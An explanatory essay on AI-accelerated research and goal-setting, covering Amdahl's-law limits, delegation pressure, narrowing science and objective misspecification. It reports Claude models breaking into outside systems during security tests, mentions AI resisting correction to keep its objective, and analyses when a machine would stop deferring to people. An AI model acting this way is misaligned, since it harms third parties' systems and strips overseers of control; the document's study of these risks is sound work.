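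### How much slow human choices would hold research back

Suppose people spend 5 days of a 100-day project deciding what to do and 95 days doing it. If AI makes the doing 50 times faster, the 95 days shrink to 1.9. The whole project then takes 6.9 days, which is about 14.5 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 5 days of deciding would remain, so the project could be at most 20 times faster.

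Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share $p$ of the work stays at human speed and the rest becomes $k$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{p + (1-p)/k}$$

Anthropic describes direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work, which leaves a wide range of possible limits:

| Share that stays at human speed | Rest 5 times faster | Rest 50 times faster | Upper limit |
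|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 9% | 3.7 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4 |

Whether choosing takes 1% of the time or 9% makes little difference while AI speeds up the rest of the work only modestly, but it makes a large difference once AI speeds up the rest much more. In the 6.9-day project, people spend 72% of the time deciding. Doubling the speed of everything else again would raise the overall speedup only from 14.5 times to 16.8, while halving the time people take to decide would raise it to 22.7.

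In March 2026, research staff at Anthropic estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI (the median of 130 responses), and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If direction-setting takes 5% of the work and AI doesn't speed it up, a fourfold gain means the rest became less than five times faster. On those numbers, the company was still far from the limit, which is a twentyfold gain.

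Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never gets good at choosing research directions. It reasons that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude can do much of this, so each researcher can direct far more work than before.

The arithmetic supports part of this claim. Research at 14.5 times the old pace would be an enormous change, and each improvement would still build on the last. But acceleration means that the pace keeps rising, and if people must still do a fixed 5% of the work, the pace levels off at 20 times the old one. To go further, people would have to decide faster, or less of the work would have to depend on their decisions. AI could help with both without having good taste, for example by summarising a month of results clearly enough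 for a team to choose its next step in an hour. Hiring more people to choose would increase the number of projects but wouldn't make any single project faster.

Other parts of the work may stay slow too. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the code, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. If checking is another 10% of the work and stays at human speed, the factor of 14.5 drops to 6. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) predicts that selection, physical evidence, validation, trust and accountable institutions will become harder constraints as reasoning becomes abundant. A team studying pain one year after a knee replacement has to wait a year for each patient, however good its AI is and however quickly the team chose the question.

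*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that AI has made judgement abundant, since models now rank job applications, draft diagnoses and write peer reviews. Economists have often said that AI makes prediction abundant but leaves human judgement scarce. The paper argues that what remains scarce is verification, legitimacy and reliable knowledge of where something came from. But most leading models barely beat guessing on the TASTE benchmark, so although a model can rank a thousand research proposals in a few hours, the supply of good judgements about research directions has grown much more slowly than the total supply.

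### The pressure to delegate the choice anyway

The speed-up formula treats all projects as equally worthwhile. Suppose one laboratory keeps people in charge of directions and works 14.5 times faster than before, while a rival lets AI choose as well and works 50 times faster. The rival gets more done in total as long as its average project is worth more than

$$\frac{14.5}{50} = 0.29$$

of a project that people chose. A laboratory in a race could therefore have a reason to hand over the choice long before AI chose as well as people do.

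This comparison assumes that the value of projects simply adds up, that bad projects do no harm, and that the rival can run so many. The last assumption is doubtful. As Anthropic notes, running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses computing power. If computing power limits both laboratories, they run the same number of experiments, and the one that chooses better projects produces more value.

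At their best, people still seem to choose better than models do. Anthropic tested models on moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and also on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time in the strong cases, compared with 64% for the best model in the detour cases. If researchers choose well four times out of five, a model with these two rates would make the better suggestion in about 29% of all decisions.

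### What people choose to study when AI does the rest

Even if people still choose the objectives, they may choose differently than they did before. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to detect AI use from titles and abstracts, and used it to identify 310,957 papers that had used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

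Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. To compare the range of topics, the researchers turned every paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely batches of papers spread out. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63% less than batches of other papers, and the range narrowed at least somewhat in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers also led to 22% less engagement among the scientists who followed them up.

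Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a move towards the areas richest in data. Most of the AI in their sample consisted of older methods, such as programs that classify images, which play no part in deciding what anyone studies. Scientists narrowed the range themselves by picking questions that suited their tools. That choice is sensible for a scientist who wants to publish more, but if thousands of scientists make it, they neglect other questions.

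The 4.63% is a difference between papers that used AI and papers that didn't. Since fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, science as a whole can't have narrowed by nearly that much. Some of these scientists may also have worked in data-rich areas before they took up AI. The researchers compared people at similar early stages of their careers, which makes the findings about output and citations more convincing but doesn't show what caused the narrowing. Their early results for language models follow the same pattern.

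Economic theory offers some reasons to expect the opposite. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans studies AI that is good at filling in the gaps between what people already know, and identifies conditions under which it leads scientists to choose more novel projects. For example, if researchers know how a material behaves at 100 and 200 degrees and AI can reliably estimate what happens at 150, they gain little by measuring it there, so a measurement at 900 degrees becomes relatively more attractive.

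*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents a related model in which the arrival of AI experts at first leads the best human experts to specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. These models describe what scientists would do if novelty were rewarded. The *Nature* data reflect current incentives, under which scientists can often get more papers and citations by staying in areas with plenty of data. Both results may be right, and a funder that wanted scientists to move to more novel questions could change what it rewards.

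### Running out of good problems

Solving problems faster could also use up the ones worth solving. Felix Feng, Brett Green, Curtis Taylor and Mark Westerfield consider this possibility in their working paper *When Solutions Are Abundant but Problems Scarce*. According to Neely (2026), in *When solutions are abundant but valuable problems are scarce*, the paper's theme is that finding a valuable problem becomes more important as solutions get easier to produce. Neely, who advises companies, adds that a polished analysis can make a badly chosen question harder to challenge. For example, a manager who has paid for a fifty-page report on how to enter a market may not want to hear that the company had no reason to enter it.

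Mathematics may already be using up good open problems faster than people find new ones. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that people are mining the collection of good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Suppose a field has 1,000 good open problems and adds 50 a year. If AI raises the number solved from 50 a year to 300, the collection shrinks by 250 a year and runs out after four years. After that, the field can solve only the 50 new problems each year, and better AI doesn't help unless it also finds good problems.

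But solving a problem often leads to new ones. If every second solution led to a new problem, the same field would take ten years to use up its backlog and could then keep solving 100 problems a year. If each solution led to at least one new problem on average, the backlog would never run out. This gives people another reason to care whether anyone understands what AI produces. A mathematician who works on a problem for years often notices others, whereas a proof that nobody has understood may not lead to new problems until somebody studies it.

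Tao also says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising directions to themselves. Tao thinks such secrecy would do serious long-term damage to a field with centuries of open exchange. It would also make good problems scarcer for everyone else, because questions that people never hear about can't inspire them to ask new ones.

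### Harm from goals that people chose

A system that lets people choose all its goals can still do a lot of damage. Russell calls one way this happens the King Midas problem. Midas, a king in Greek myth, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got exactly what he asked for. In Ovid's version, he happily tests his power on a twig, a stone and an apple, and sees his mistake only when he sits down to eat.

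The early success is part of the problem. Suppose a company has ten engineers, and having $a$ of them work on its website's speed and $b$ on the site's reliability is worth $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ to the company. The company tells an AI system to make the website faster and lets it assign the engineers, but doesn't mention reliability.

| What the system has done | Engineers on speed | Engineers on reliability | Value to the company |
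|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, with four engineers idle | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| Put the idle engineers on speed | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| Put everyone on speed | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The first change helps a lot, and a manager who saw it would probably trust the system more. The second leaves the company worse off than it was before either change. This is a small example of a result Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for objectives that cover only part of what a user cares about. A weaker system that made only the first change would have done no harm.

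In the Midas myth, the god who granted the wish agreed to undo it, but an AI system with a badly specified objective might try to stop people from correcting it. Keeping its objective and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any final goal.

Harm can also come from how a system pursues a reasonable task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The instructions didn't specify which systems the exercise covered. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

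The company had said in July that the first three cases were closer to operational failures, and that the models seemed to attack real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. After a closer analysis, it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and a reckless model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

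To investigate, Anthropic restarted models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target was a real company and assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model had stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

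Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done, so the incidents differ from the familiar story of a machine that develops its own ambitions. The models were bad at dropping an aim that no longer made sense, which is part of goal-setting. In Bratman's terms, their override wasn't sensitive enough. A human tester who could find the answer only by breaking into a stranger's computer would probably have asked whether something was wrong with the test.

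One of the incidents complicates this account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did question whether to continue. It tried to abandon the task, but its developers had given it no way to stop, and it then broke into outside systems.

The incidents were rare, and Anthropic found no others of similar severity in a search of about 481 million transcripts. It also ran these tests without the safeguards on its released models. But in a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one. Anthropic is assessing its own products, but it has given METR, which evaluates AI models, access to investigate independently.

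### Should AI systems be able to revise their objectives?

These cases suggest that systems would be safer if they could question what people ask of them, an ability that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want machines to have. But a system that can reject bad goals can also reject good ones.

Suppose a company gives its AI system 1,000 assignments, of which 10 would cause serious harm. The system objects to 9 of those 10, but also to 2% of the harmless ones, or about 20. If the system stops and asks whenever it objects, people have to review about 29 assignments and can prevent the serious harm from nine of them. If it instead replaces each assignment it objects to with a goal it prefers, it turns about 20 useful assignments into work nobody asked for, and the people in charge may not find out for some time.

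A system can therefore provide most of the gain from dissent if it notices when something is wrong and has a way to stop, even if it doesn't act on goals of its own. Stopping can do harm, for example when software is halfway through adjusting a patient's medication, but people can usually reverse a pause more easily than an attack on somebody's computers.

Safety research provides a stronger argument for letting AI choose directions. Much of it lacks the clear score that capabilities research often has. Suppose people have to do 5% of the work in capabilities research and 30% in safety research. If AI makes the rest 50 times faster, capabilities research becomes 14.5 times faster and safety research only 3.2 times. These percentages are invented, but if safety research does need more human direction, a lasting gap in AI judgement would leave it further and further behind. People gave a scoring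 rule to the Claude agents that worked out how a weak model could supervise a stronger one, so their success doesn't show how agents would do without one.

Anthropic describes a future in which models with enough research taste find solutions to the safety problem that people have missed, or are wise enough to halt development if they can't. It also describes one in which the occasional misalignment of today's models compounds as they build their successors, until people lose control. Suppose each new model has a 99% chance of keeping the aims that its developers intended, independently of the others. The chance that 50 models in a row all do so is

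$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

Human checks between generations would improve these odds if people could tell when something had gone wrong. But safety research, where AI judgement would help most, is also one of the fields where people are least able to check it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research lacks clear scores largely because people find it hard to judge. People would therefore find it equally hard to notice that an AI system was steering the research badly.

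Choosing research directions is a different ability from adopting new final goals, however. A system could decide which safety experiments to run while people kept the research aim fixed. It would mostly be picking subgoals and making vague aims precise. Heidari and Mohseni's direction test would still require accountable people to set the priorities.

According to Wang's Resolution Problem, an agent could settle hard choices the way people do only by changing what it wants. But users usually want an agent to act on their values, and one that resolved a hard choice by acquiring a new preference might start to act on its own. An agent can pick at random when little is at stake and otherwise ask people when there is time, so the difficult cases are both important and urgent, such as when a rescue robot can reach only one of two groups. Even in those cases, people can decide beforehand what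 principles the agent should follow.

A system that could change its final goals would also be harder to predict. Tests before release can assess only the goals a system has at the time. Anthropic's audits did not reveal the recklessness the company later found, even though the models were pursuing tasks that its testers had written. If the goals could also change, a good test result would become outdated without anyone knowing when.

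Fixing the goals permanently isn't safe either, because people might fix the wrong ones. To try to avoid both dangers, Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to people and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it goes ahead, it can expect $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If it first asks a person who always knows which is true, it can expect 6, because the person will stop the plan whenever it is bad. So the machine has a reason to let people correct it.

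People make mistakes, though. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

which falls below 2 once $e$ is greater than 0.4. A machine that had reason to think people were wrong that often would stop asking, even though it still wanted only what was good for them. Anyone who thinks that people have the right to decide would want it to go on asking. Developers would then have to make deference a rule that doesn't depend on the machine's opinion of human judgement, and accept that the machine will sometimes obey an instruction it has correctly recognised as a mistake.
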